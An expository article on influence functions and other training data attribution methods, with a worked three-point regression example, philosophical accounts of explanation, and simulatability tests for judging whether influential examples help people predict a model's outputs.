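# Can training examples explain what a model does at test time? Simulatability as a test of influence-based explanations

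## How the influence of a training example is defined and computed

A machine-learning model is trained on examples, each consisting of an input and the label or text that the model should produce for it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs are close to these targets. Training data attribution methods take one output of the trained model and score each training example by its contribution to that output. The most widely used are influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and machine-learning researchers began to use seriously in 2017.

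Developers use influence scores to find mislabelled data and trace errors. They can also show people the top-scoring examples as an explanation. For instance, someone who wants to know why a spam filter blocked a message might see the few training messages that contributed most to the decision. Experiments can test whether such examples help that person understand the filter. The main test is simulatability, which is whether people who have seen the explanation predict the model's outputs better than people who have not. What the examples could convey depends on what the influence score measures, because the score determines which examples are shown.

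### Loss, gradient and leave-one-out retraining

The loss measures how badly a model does on one example. It is at or near zero when the output matches the target, and it grows as the output moves away from the target. For a classifier that reports probabilities, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the example's label. A model's parameters are its internal numbers, which may be a single slope or billions of network weights. Training adjusts the parameters to make the total loss over the training examples as small as possible.

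The gradient of a loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training consists largely of moving the parameters against the gradient, which lowers the loss. If training reaches a true minimum, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero. Most of the individual gradients are still nonzero, so some shift of the parameters would reduce the loss on each of those examples, but these shifts point in different directions and cancel out.

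Leave-one-out retraining is the direct way to measure what one training example contributed. It deletes the example, trains the model again on the rest, and compares the two models on the test input. The University of Pennsylvania's *Explainability* (2024), a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a classifier that labels a picture "dog" with 82% confidence, and with 79% confidence after retraining without one image. The loss rises from 0.198 to 0.236, so the deleted image had raised the model's confidence in "dog".

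Ranking every training example by this method requires retraining the model at least once per example. Each example needs more than one run, because networks trained on the same data still differ with their random starting points and the order of the data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that in a small network this noise hid the effect of single deletions until the experimenters averaged over a very large number of runs. Even with a training set of only 1,024 text sequences, *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of deleting each of 50 examples on GPT2-small, a small language model. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each lacked one example.

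### The influence formula

Influence functions change the weight of a training example very slightly instead of deleting it. If the loss on an example z counts for slightly more in the total training loss, by an amount ε, the best parameters shift a little, and calculus gives that shift from the finished model without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) derives this for models that have reached the minimum of a smooth, strictly convex training loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point.

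The gradient of the loss on z is g(z), and the gradient of the loss on the test input t is g(t). The Hessian of the total training loss, H, is the table of that loss's second derivatives, which describes how fast its gradient changes as the parameters change.

1. At the original parameters θ, the gradient of the total training loss is zero.
2. With the extra weight ε on z, the minimum moves to θ + δ, where the gradient of the new total is zero.
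3. For a small shift, the gradient of the old total at θ + δ is roughly Hδ, and the extra weight adds roughly ε g(z). These two must cancel, so δ = −ε H⁻¹ g(z).
4. The loss on the test input changes by roughly g(t)ᵀδ, which is each parameter's shift times the slope of the test loss in that parameter, added up. Dividing by ε gives the rate of change:

**influence of z on t = −g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)**

Deleting z removes its whole weight, so ε = −1 and the estimated change in the test loss is the negative of the influence. This derivation sums the training loss over the n examples, whereas Koh and Liang average it. Their Hessian is therefore n times smaller, their scores are n times larger, and deletion corresponds to ε = −1/n. Both conventions give the same ranking of the examples.

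The training gradient g(z) describes how the example pulls on the parameters. An example that the model already fits perfectly has zero gradient and therefore no influence, whatever its content, while an example with a high loss can have a lot. Koh and Liang conclude from this that outliers can dominate a model's parameters.

The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters. Where the training loss curves steeply, the same pull shifts the parameters less, because moving them would raise the loss on the other examples more. Koh and Liang demonstrate the effect of this factor using a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the Hessian out, every training image of a 7 appeared helpful for a test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared harmful, only because pixel values are never negative and any two images therefore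 overlap. When they included it, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful.

The test gradient g(t) picks out the part of the parameter change that affects the loss on the test input t. A training example can shift the parameters a long way and still have no influence on t if the loss on t is flat in the direction of the shift.

Because of the minus sign, a training example has a negative influence if adding weight to it lowers the loss on the test input (a helpful example) and a positive influence if it raises that loss (a harmful one). Koh and Liang define the score this way, as does *FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020), a paper on speeding up the calculation. The opposite convention is also common. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), for example, a positive score marks a training example that supports the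 prediction.

That paper also measures the loss against the label the model predicted, whereas other work uses the correct label. The choice matters only when the model is wrong, because a training example that pushed the model towards its mistaken output is then helpful with respect to the predicted label but harmful with respect to the correct one. An explanation of an error therefore has to state which label was used.

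### A worked example

A model with one parameter is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the line y = ax is fitted to three training examples, A at (1, 1), B at (1, 3) and C at (2, 2), with half the squared error as the loss. The gradient of the loss on an example (x, y) is x(ax − y). Over the three examples, these gradients sum to 6a − 8, which is zero at a = 4/3. The Hessian of the summed loss is the derivative of 6a − 8 with respect to a, which is 6.

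Let the test input be x = 1 with target 1, the same point as A. The fitted line predicts 4/3 there, so the test loss is 0.056 and the test gradient is 1/3. The influence of C is then −(1/3) × (1/6) × (4/3), or −0.074. The last column of the table comes from deleting each example in turn and refitting the line.

| Training example | Gradient at a = 4/3 | Influence on the test loss | Estimated change if deleted | Actual change if deleted |
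|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 1/3 | −0.019 | +0.019 | +0.024 |
| B (1, 3) | −5/3 | +0.093 | −0.093 | −0.056 |
| C (2, 2) | 4/3 | −0.074 | +0.074 | +0.444 |

A and C are helpful because they lie on the line y = x, which passes through the test point, while B is harmful because it raises the slope. The three influences add up to zero for any test input, since the gradients add up to zero at the minimum.

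The most helpful example is C, although A is identical to the test point. C is twice as far from the origin as A, so the fitted line misses C by twice as much, and a given change in slope moves the prediction at C twice as far. Together, these effects make C's pull on the slope four times that of A. An explanation that showed only the most helpful training example would therefore omit A and show C, whose input and target both differ from those of the test point.

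The estimates have the right signs but the wrong sizes, so they also rank the examples incorrectly. B has the largest estimated effect, followed by C and then A. When the examples are actually deleted, C has by far the largest effect, which the formula underestimates by a factor of six. The estimate for B is impossible because it would lower a loss of 0.056 by 0.093, and a squared error cannot be negative.

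The formula has two sources of error here. First, the Hessian of 6 includes the curvature from C. Without C, the Hessian is only 2, so the slope moves three times as far as the formula predicts, to 2 instead of 1.56. For least squares, the Carnegie Mellon lecture notes *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) give an exact correction, which divides the predicted change in slope by 1 − h. Here h is the example's leverage, the share of the model's prediction for an example that comes from the example's own target. Leverage is 2/3 for C and 1/6 for A and for B, so the correction factors are 3 and 1.2. Second, the formula treats the test loss as a straight line, although it is a curve. Even with the correct new slope of 2, the straight line gives a rise in test loss of 0.222 for deleting C, half the true figure.

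Three data points are an extreme case, since each one is a large share of the total. But *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) applies the leverage correction to logistic regression on image, text and audio data, and finds that the uncorrected formula typically underestimates the effect of deletions there too. The underestimate is largest when the model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. The formula is much more accurate when there is plenty of data. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits, picked a test image that it misclassified, and retrained without each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. The estimated and actual changes in loss matched closely. The formula is less reliable for deep neural networks because they usually violate the assumptions in its derivation, as *Under the Influence*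 (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### From regression diagnostics to neural networks

Statisticians began measuring the influence of individual observations as a precaution. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, wanted to check whether a fitted regression depended on a single unusual observation. Analysts at the time looked at residuals, the gaps between the data and the fit, and some also looked at the variances of the residuals, which reflect leverage. Cook combined the two into one measure of how far the estimated coefficients move when an observation is removed. A closed formula computes this measure from the full fit, without a separate regression for each observation.

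In one of Cook's examples, a model relates employment from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The model fitted 1956 worst, relative to the expected error, but 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, had the greatest effect on the coefficients. That year had neither the largest residual nor the largest leverage. Cook also derived a version of the measure that compares the prediction at one chosen point with and without a given observation. Modern influence scores estimate the same quantity, apart from the scale.

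Most of the statistical work that followed dealt with small datasets. Koh and Liang mention a 1980 study with 24 observations and 10 parameters, for which exact solutions were practical. For a network with millions of parameters, inverting the Hessian H is impractical because it has as many rows and columns as there are parameters. Koh and Liang instead approximate the vector s = H⁻¹g(t) iteratively, without ever forming H. Their method relies on the fact that multiplying the Hessian of one example's loss by a vector takes about as much computation as one gradient. It starts with s = g(t) and repeatedly replaces s with g(t) + s − Hs. Once s stops changing, Hs must equal g(t), so s is the desired vector. The losses must be scaled beforehand so that the steps converge. Each step uses a randomly drawn training example instead of the full dataset to estimate H. Once s has been computed for a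 test input, finding the influence of each training example takes only one gradient and its dot product with s.

In one of Koh and Liang's cases, influence scores identified the few training examples behind an error. The model predicted whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital, using a training set of about 20,000 patients. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children from this set, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The resulting model misclassified many children in the test data. For one such child, the influence scores of the four remaining training children were 30 to 40 times those of the next most influential patients. Inspecting the model's coefficients had not exposed the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. The case favours the method because the experimenters had planted a fault confined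 to four records.

Computing influence was still slow for language tasks. Guo and colleagues worked with a text classifier that had about 14.7 million trainable parameters and some 390,000 training examples, and the original procedure took more than two hours to find the most influential examples for a single test input. They cut this to about a minute and a half by shortlisting candidates, tuning the estimate of H⁻¹g(t) and spreading the work over four graphics processors. The online tutorial *Influence functions* describes a version adapted to large language models. It measures influence on the log-probability of a particular completion after a particular prompt, and it replaces the full Hessian with an approximation that handles each layer of the network separately.

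### Other ways to rank training examples

Several cheaper scores compete with influence as a way of choosing which examples to show.

Gradient similarity keeps the two gradients and drops the Hessian. Sindlinger and colleagues describe this formally as setting the Hessian to the identity matrix. Training examples rank high if their gradients point the same way as the gradient of the test input. In the three-point example, gradient similarity gives the same order as influence, because with one parameter the Hessian only rescales the scores. With many parameters the order can change, as it did for the handwritten 7s.

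A nearest-neighbour ranking orders the training examples by how close their internal representations in the model are to that of the test input, with the closest first. Each representation is a list of numbers, usually taken from the last layer before the output. The distance ignores a training example's label and how well the model fits it. If the input x serves as the representation in the three-point example, A and B tie for first place, though one is helpful and the other harmful, and C comes last.

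In real models, the training examples nearest to a test example only partly overlap with the most influential ones. Guo and colleagues, who used nearest neighbours to shortlist examples, found that the closest 5,000 training examples contained about 20% of the most influential ones, compared with roughly 1.5% for a random selection of the same size. The closest 50,000 contained close to 60%. Koh and Liang studied an image classifier that distinguished dogs from fish, and found that some of the training images that helped most with a test picture of a fish were dogs whose representations in the model were very different from that of the fish.

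Lexical retrieval does not use the model, so it returns the same training examples for a given input whether the model's answer was right or wrong. BM25, a standard formula from search engines, scores a training text by the words it shares with the test input, giving more credit for rare words and less for matches in long texts. Word order does not affect the score. Search systems normally discard very common words before scoring, but Sindlinger and colleagues had to keep them in their tests of grammar, where a correct and an incorrect sentence sometimes differ only in a word such as "not".

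## What it means to say that training examples explain an output

A developer who calls the top-ranked training examples for an output its explanation could mean that the examples helped cause the output, that they resemble the test input in the model's internal representation, or that they display a pattern the model learned and applied. Suppose a spam filter blocks a message about a prize, and the developer shows the recipient three prize offers from the training data. If the examples are causes, the filter would have been less likely to block the message without them. If they are only similar, the filter represents all four messages in much the same way, but removing the three from the training data might not change the output. If they display the pattern, the recipient can learn from them that the filter blocks prize offers and expect it to block the next one.

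### Causes

The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The causes of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and the upbringing that made the driver reckless. People who name different items as "the cause" agree about the history and differ only over which part matters for their purposes. By this standard, a list of influential training examples explains an output as long as the examples are among its causes, even if the reader can do nothing with the list. Lewis still considers a correct explanation worse if it gives too little information, covers a part of the history the recipient doesn't care about, or leaves the recipient unable to pick out the useful part. A handful of examples from a training set of hundreds of thousands could have all three faults.

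Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, also requires an explanation to show how the outcome would change if conditions were different. The textbook formula for the electric field around a long charged wire does this, because it gives the field for any charge density and any distance from the wire. The relevant changes are interventions, which alter one condition and affect the outcome only through that condition. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but moving the dial by hand does not cause one, so the barometer reading does not explain the storm. Woodward discusses general regularities and leaves single events for later work, though he expects his account to cover them.

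Retraining a model without one example is close to an intervention in this sense, if the experimenter fixes the random seed or averages over many seeds. Influence scores estimate the result of this retraining, so they concern what the model would have done with different training data. But someone who wants to predict a model's behavior usually wants to know what the same model would do with a different input. A list of influential examples helps with that only if the reader can work out from it what the model learned.

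### Resemblances and patterns

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) distinguishes transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about an output without necessarily revealing the mechanism. He classes explanation by example as post-hoc. The version he describes, which Caruana and colleagues suggested in 1999, shows the test input's nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation. He compares this to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment.

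*Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey by Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), treats similar examples and influential examples as separate forms of explanation. A similar example can be correlated with the output without helping to cause it. For instance, a close neighbour that the model already fits perfectly has no influence on the output.

A reader who grasps the pattern has something closer to the formula for the charged wire, namely a rule that gives the output for untried inputs. Neither causal influence nor resemblance guarantees that the examples convey such a rule.

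### Why this output and not another

People who ask for an explanation often have an alternative in mind. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which formally models such requests for use in AI, describes the typical question as "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is something that did not happen. Lewis's example is his visit to Melbourne in 1979. An invitation from Monash University explains why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford. His liking for good friends and nice scenery was also a cause of the trip, but would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford.

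Ordinary influence scores do not make this distinction when a classifier has more than two labels. Suppose it labels a picture "dog", and the user wants to know why it did not choose "wolf". The relevant quantity is the loss for "dog" minus the loss for "wolf". Since influence is linear in the test gradient, it can be computed by subtraction:

**influence on "dog rather than wolf" = influence on the "dog" loss − influence on the "wolf" loss**

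A training image might have an influence of −0.05 on the "dog" loss and −0.04 on the "wolf" loss because it mostly taught the model to tell furry animals from vehicles. A second image might have influences of −0.03 and +0.03. The first helps "dog" more, but the contrastive scores are −0.01 and −0.06, so the second explains much better why the label was not "wolf". With only two labels, the contrastive scores would rank images in the same order as their influence on the "dog" loss, because anything that raises one label's probability lowers the other's.

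In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton argues that Lewis's account is incomplete. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still be a cause of the actual trip and not of the alternative one, but it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton therefore requires a cause of what happened that has no counterpart for the alternative. For a classifier, this is a reason to show harmful examples alongside helpful ones, because an image that favoured "dog" explains little if an equally strong one favoured "wolf".

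Peter Lipton also discusses contrasts between two actual cases, such as why Smith contracted paresis, a complication of syphilis, when Jones did not. Smith's untreated syphilis explains this only if Jones had none. A user might ask why the spam filter blocked one message and let another through. The filter handled both with the same parameters, learned from the same training set, so the difference must lie in the messages. Training examples can help only by drawing attention to a feature that one message has and the other lacks, and the reader must again see the pattern.

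### The argument in four premises

The case for showing people influential examples can be set out as follows:

1. The output depends on the training data.
2. The listed examples are those whose weight matters most to it.
3. A person who reads them can infer the pattern the model learned.
4. A person who has the pattern can foresee what the model does.

The first two premises are enough for an explanation in Lewis's sense. A usable account of the model needs all four.

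**Premise 1** is the least controversial, since training sets the parameters from the data. In Koh and Liang's hospital case, removing 20 children from the training set made the model misclassify many others. The main objection is that the data only partly explain the output. Zachary Lipton uses the term "algorithmic transparency" for an understanding of the learning algorithm itself. Linear models have it because one can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Deep networks lack this transparency, and two training runs on the same data can give different answers to the same input. When they do, the data cannot explain why the model gave one answer rather than the other. Lewis similarly concludes that one can describe the causes of a chance event without being able to explain why one outcome occurred rather than another.

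**Premise 2** is a claim about what would happen if the training data changed, so the way to test it is to retrain the model. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov ran such a test on BERT, an early transformer language model. They trained it on 10,000 examples for each of two tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, and natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence implies another. For each test input, they removed the 10% of training examples that most supported the prediction and retrained with five random seeds. The model's confidence in its predictions fell by an average of 6.0% on reviews and 11.6% on inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% on reviews and left it almost unchanged on inference.

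This is good evidence that the ranking carries information about BERT. But each test removed 1,000 examples and an explanation shows only a handful, so the result does not show that the top few are the right ones. The general objection to premise 2 is that the influence formula relies on assumptions that deep networks violate. The formula also scores examples one at a time. If a training set contains fifty near-copies of a message, deleting any one may change the output little, even though together they determine it.

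**Premise 3** is best supported by tasks where saliency maps, the usual alternative, do badly. A saliency map highlights the input words that most affected the output. Han and colleagues argue that this suits film reviews, where a single word such as "dull" can decide the answer, but fails when the answer depends on how several words relate. In one of their test pairs, the model must decide whether "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". It correctly answers yes, but highlighting individual words cannot show whether it has understood the passive voice. The most influential training pairs have nothing to do with managers or secretaries, but in all of them the two sentences share many words. From this, Han and colleagues conclude that the model may be relying on word overlap instead of grammar.

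The study also checked whether saliency maps and influential examples agree. The two methods were largely consistent on film reviews but not on natural language inference. The disagreement does not show which method is right, and Han and colleagues left the question of how people would interpret either one to future work.

The main objection to premise 3 is that a few examples usually fit several patterns. Poché and colleagues describe two objects that are both red and round. A person may assume that the colour made them similar when the model relied on the shape. The manager and secretary example has the same problem. Some of its influential training pairs, like the test pair, also reverse the order of phrases between the two sentences, so a reader could take either overlap or reversal to be the pattern. Han and colleagues accept that finding a feature in the top examples is necessary but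 not sufficient for concluding that the model used it.

**Premise 4** is plausible when the pattern is a simple rule. Someone who knows that a filter blocks every prize offer can predict its response to the next one. But a real pattern may not be enough to predict the output. Han and colleagues used 30 test pairs from HANS, a diagnostic dataset in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. For each pair, they fitted a curve relating the influence of training examples to their word overlap. A larger coefficient means that overlap is more concentrated among the most influential examples, both helpful and harmful. The average coefficient was 0.00328 when the model answered that the first sentence implied the second and 0.00330 when it answered otherwise. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the model detects the overlap in both cases. A reader could not, however,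 use the overlap among the most influential examples to predict which answer the model gave.

Patterns can also have opposing effects. When Han and colleagues added a negation to the second sentence, the coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. A reader who had correctly learned that overlap favours "yes" would still need to know how much a "not" offsets that effect.

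Another question is which new inputs the pattern covers. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, raise it for explanations that cite the nearest stored example. One could say that the example applies to every input for which it is the nearest, but a person cannot check this without access to the other stored examples. A maximum distance would be easier to check, but if the distance is between internal representations, a person still needs the model to measure it.

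Simulation tests premises 3 and 4 together. If the examples don't help people predict the model's output, people may have missed the pattern, or they may have found it but been unable to apply it. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by describing the pattern to some participants. If the examples do help, that doesn't confirm premise 2, because examples chosen by word matching might help just as much. Retraining provides no evidence about what a person can learn from the examples.

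### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. It is plausible if it looks convincing to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Han and colleagues describe influence functions as "in a sense inherently 'faithful'", because they identify the training examples most responsible for a prediction. That description applies only to the list of examples, and only if premise 2 holds. A reader can still infer the wrong pattern from a correct list and form an unfaithful account of the model.

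Dasgupta and colleagues divide faithfulness into two measurable properties. Consistency is the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same output. Sufficiency is the probability that, when the explanation given for one input also applies to another, both get the same output, even if the second input was given a different explanation. For example, if "contains a zebra" explains why a classifier labelled one photograph "savannah", then other photographs with zebras should get that label too, including one whose own explanation is "contains a baobab tree".

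These measures are hard to apply to influential examples because two inputs seldom have exactly the same top examples in the same order. If every input has its own list, consistency is trivially perfect because there is nothing to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that faithfulness cannot be verified from samples unless there is some compression, with many inputs sharing each explanation. Sufficiency would be more informative, but it requires a rule for when a list applies to a new input, which is the difficulty with premise 4.

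Plausibility is easier to achieve. According to Poché and colleagues, user studies have generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. This finding is about persuasion and would hold even if the examples had no effect on the model. Zachary Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He compares this to college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to qualities such as "leadership" that often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

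### Explanation as a guide to changing the data

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, defends attribution on different grounds. It argues that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation, for developers deciding what to train the next model on. A ranking of documents applies only to the training run that produced it, but if developers can work out why those documents mattered, they can look for the same property in new data. This defence does not depend on people predicting individual outputs.

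Matlin and colleagues treat any pattern a person sees in the top documents as a hypothesis, since shared words, a common source or a similar structure could all produce the same scores. They cite Coalson and colleagues (2025), who used influence scores to find the training text behind toxic outputs in a small language model. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, because the document scores mixed the effects of toxic passages with those of common function words and odd isolated tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues separated these effects into clusters and penalised the toxic ones during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

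The first attempt would have misled anyone who accepted the top documents without question. The second worked because the researchers tested their interpretation by changing the training, which someone who sees only a few examples cannot do. Even so, Matlin and colleagues hold that a successful change to the data does not prove the explanation behind it was right.

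## What simulatability measures, and what a fair test needs

Simulation tests check whether people can learn enough from influential examples to predict a model's outputs. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed such tests because researchers often judged interpretability by intuition. In their view, the best evidence for an explanation comes from a real task, such as doctors using it to diagnose patients. Prediction tasks are a simpler substitute that people without special training can do.

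*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) calls a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. The person is the simulator, and the model being predicted is the task model. A second model can act as the simulator, which is cheaper than recruiting people. The simulator's aim is to predict the task model's output, even when that output is wrong. If a spam filter blocks a genuine bank statement, the right prediction is "blocked".

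### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output on that input. Hase and Bansal object that many explanations make this task trivial. For example, LIME, which approximates a complex model with a simple one around a single input, reports a predicted probability that all but reveals the output. They therefore explain one set of inputs and test people on another. Their participants studied 16 inputs with the true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 inputs with explanations and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again.

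In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask the person what change to the input would produce a different output. Hase and Bansal supply the changed input and ask what the model will output, because open-ended answers are harder to collect at scale. Suppose a filter blocked "You have won a prize, click here", and the explanation is three training messages. The person might be asked whether the filter would also block "You have won a prize, see you at the ceremony".

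Since the simulator already knows the original output, copying it from the explanation doesn't help. But a simulator can still do well by assuming the output stays the same. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, measure how often this happens as the share of predictions that repeat the model's original answer. Hase and Bansal guard against it by choosing changes that alter the output half the time.

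A fair test also depends on how the inputs are changed. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that altering one feature at a time misses interactions between features, while inserting random words produces unnatural inputs. If the new input is too far from the original, the simulator needs knowledge that the explanation doesn't provide. They illustrate this with a case from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), in which a model says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The simulator must then predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Someone who understood the explanation perfectly could fail because it doesn't indicate what weight the model would give a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing real records, such as those of two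 patients, that differ in at most two features.

### The gain from an explanation

People can often predict a model fairly well without any explanation, so their accuracy alone says little about its value. The usual score is the difference it makes:

**gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it**

If simulators correctly predict 62% of outputs without the explanation and 70% with it, the gain is 8 percentage points. A negative gain means the explanation misled them.

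The higher the simulator's accuracy without the explanation, the less room there is for the explanation to improve it. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which is one minus the accuracy without the explanation. An improvement from 60% to 70% scores 25%, and one from 90% to 95% scores 50%. This normalised score is noisy when the accuracy without the explanation is already close to 100%. It also cannot reach 100% if the task model's answers vary from run to run. For one language model, Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a simulator that always named the model's most likely answer would reach only 77.8%.

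The two conditions should differ only in the explanation. Hase and Bansal's participants saw the same study inputs and outputs first without explanations and then with them, so the comparison controls for what they could learn from the inputs and outputs alone. But they also saw everything twice, and a second look may help by itself. A stricter design would include a group that sees everything a second time without explanations.

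### A protocol for training examples

None of the five methods that Hase and Bansal tested uses influence scores, but their forward design can accommodate training examples:

1. **Choose the test inputs.** The experimenter records the task model's outputs and selects equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones for each label. With two labels, a simulator who always gives the true label then scores 50%.
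2. **Introduce the task model.** The simulator studies a separate set of inputs with the model's outputs, but no training examples. The instructions make clear that the goal is to predict the model, not to give the right answer.
3. **Collect baseline predictions.** The simulator predicts the output for each test input.
4. **Show the examples.** The simulator returns to the study inputs, each now accompanied by its most influential training examples. The test inputs have no examples attached.
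5. **Collect new predictions.** The simulator predicts every test output again. Allowing people to skip inputs would favour explanations that apply to only a few cases.
6. **Calculate the gain.** The experimenter subtracts the baseline accuracy from the new accuracy.

The experimenter must also decide whether the training examples stay visible during the last round of predictions. Hase and Bansal's participants could not look back at the study material, and some found it hard to remember. With five training examples for each of 16 study inputs, participants would have 80 texts to remember, so if the texts are hidden, a low gain may reflect poor memory.

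Test designers must also decide whether to show each example's training label or the finished model's prediction for it, since the two may differ. The training label is the one that influenced the model. The prediction shows how the model behaves, so it would be informative even if the example had no influence on the model. *I-CEE* (2023), which selects example images to suit a user's expertise, pairs them with the model's predictions. In a test of influential examples, the comparison examples must have the same kind of label as the influential ones.

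In another version of the test, the simulator sees the training examples retrieved for the input whose output it must predict. Guo and colleagues automated this by training a simulator further on examples that were influential for the test inputs. This version comes closer to testing an explanation of a single output, but it makes controls essential. The table uses invented accuracies to show how such controls work.

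| What accompanies the test input | Invented accuracy | What the condition controls for |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 60% | What the simulator can predict from the input alone |
| Random training examples | 63% | General familiarity with the data and its labels |
| Random training examples with the predicted label | 76% | Copying the label |
| Nearest neighbours with the predicted label | 79% | Similarity to the test input |
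| Influential examples with the predicted label | 80% | |

Influential examples bring a gain of 20 points over no examples. Random examples with the same label bring a gain of 16 points, and nearest neighbours 19. Only the remaining one point is evidence that the influence calculation found something more useful than similar examples. If an experiment compared only influential examples with no examples, all 20 points would appear to come from influence. When the influential examples have mixed labels, the label-matched controls need the same mixture.

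*DIVINE* (2021) also uses random examples as a control in testing whether people can reconstruct a whole model. Participants drew the boundary between two classes after seeing the most influential points, a more diverse selection of influential points, or random points.

Each condition should also show the same amount of material. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) equalised the number of distinct word pieces shown when comparing explanations that highlight single words with others that highlight whole phrases. For training examples, the equivalent is to match both their number and their length.

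### Label leakage

An explanation leaks the label if it gives away the output it should explain. Influential examples are prone to this because extra weight on a training example usually pushes the model towards that example's label on similar inputs. If a spam filter outputs "spam", the most helpful examples are therefore often labelled "spam" too. A reader who has learned nothing about the filter can predict its output by copying the label from five such examples. Adding harmful examples does not solve the problem if the reader knows which ones they are, because when there are only two labels, harmful examples tend to have the opposite label to the output.

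To select the examples that most helped the predicted label, the experimenter also has to know the model's prediction, which is what the reader is supposed to guess. If the influence scores use the correct label instead, the helpful examples tend to suggest that label, and a reader who guesses it will mispredict the model's output whenever the model is wrong.

Hiding the labels only partly prevents leakage, because readers can usually guess that an enthusiastic film review was labelled positive. It also stops them from noticing when a training example has the wrong label. Training examples give readers new text as well as labels. Sun and colleagues were less concerned about leakage in their own tests because the highlighted words were already in the input.

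Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed a score to account for leakage in explanations written as ordinary sentences. They estimate that human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time for multiple-choice commonsense questions and about 97% of the time for natural language inference. They do not consider this a fault in itself, and a good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious. They want to know whether the explanation's content helps beyond revealing the answer.

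For each case, their simulator makes one prediction from the input alone, one from the explanation alone and one from both. A case counts as leaking if the prediction from the explanation alone is correct. The gain compares the prediction from both with the prediction from the input alone, and the score averages it separately for the two groups:

**leakage-adjusted gain = ½ × (average gain in leaking cases + average gain in non-leaking cases)**

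Both groups count equally, regardless of size. For training examples, "the explanation alone" means the examples and their labels without the test input. If the simulators are people, no one should see the same case in more than one form. Hase and colleagues followed this rule when they acted as simulators themselves.

The following numbers are invented. Out of 100 cases, 80 leak and 20 do not.

| Group | Correct without examples | Correct with examples | Gain |
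|---|---|---|---|
| 80 leaking cases | 48 (60%) | 64 (80%) | +20 points |
| 20 non-leaking cases | 10 (50%) | 8 (40%) | −10 points |
| All 100 cases | 58 (58%) | 72 (72%) | +14 points |

The raw gain is 14 points, but the leakage-adjusted gain is only (20 − 10) / 2 = 5 points. Most of the apparent benefit came from cases where the examples gave away the output.

Simulator accuracy and the adjusted gain can diverge even more in real results. On the commonsense questions, Hase and colleagues tested a system that wrote each explanation with its chosen answer in view. Their simulator predicted 92.3% of the outputs correctly with these explanations and 90.1% with human-written ones. However, the adjusted gain was −1.3 points for the system's explanations, indistinguishable from zero, and 14.7 points for the human-written ones.

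The adjusted score has weaknesses when the explanation is a set of labelled examples. With only two labels, a simulator who guesses at random from the examples will be right half the time, so many cases will count as leaking by luck. The non-leaking group will consist largely of cases in which the labels pointed to the wrong output, so we should expect a loss there even if the texts are informative. The small group can also dominate the result. In the invented case, one more correct prediction among the 20 non-leaking cases would raise the adjusted gain by 2.5 points but the raw gain by only one. Comparing against random examples with matching labels is therefore a useful second check, because it holds the labels fixed instead of sorting cases by whether the labels helped.

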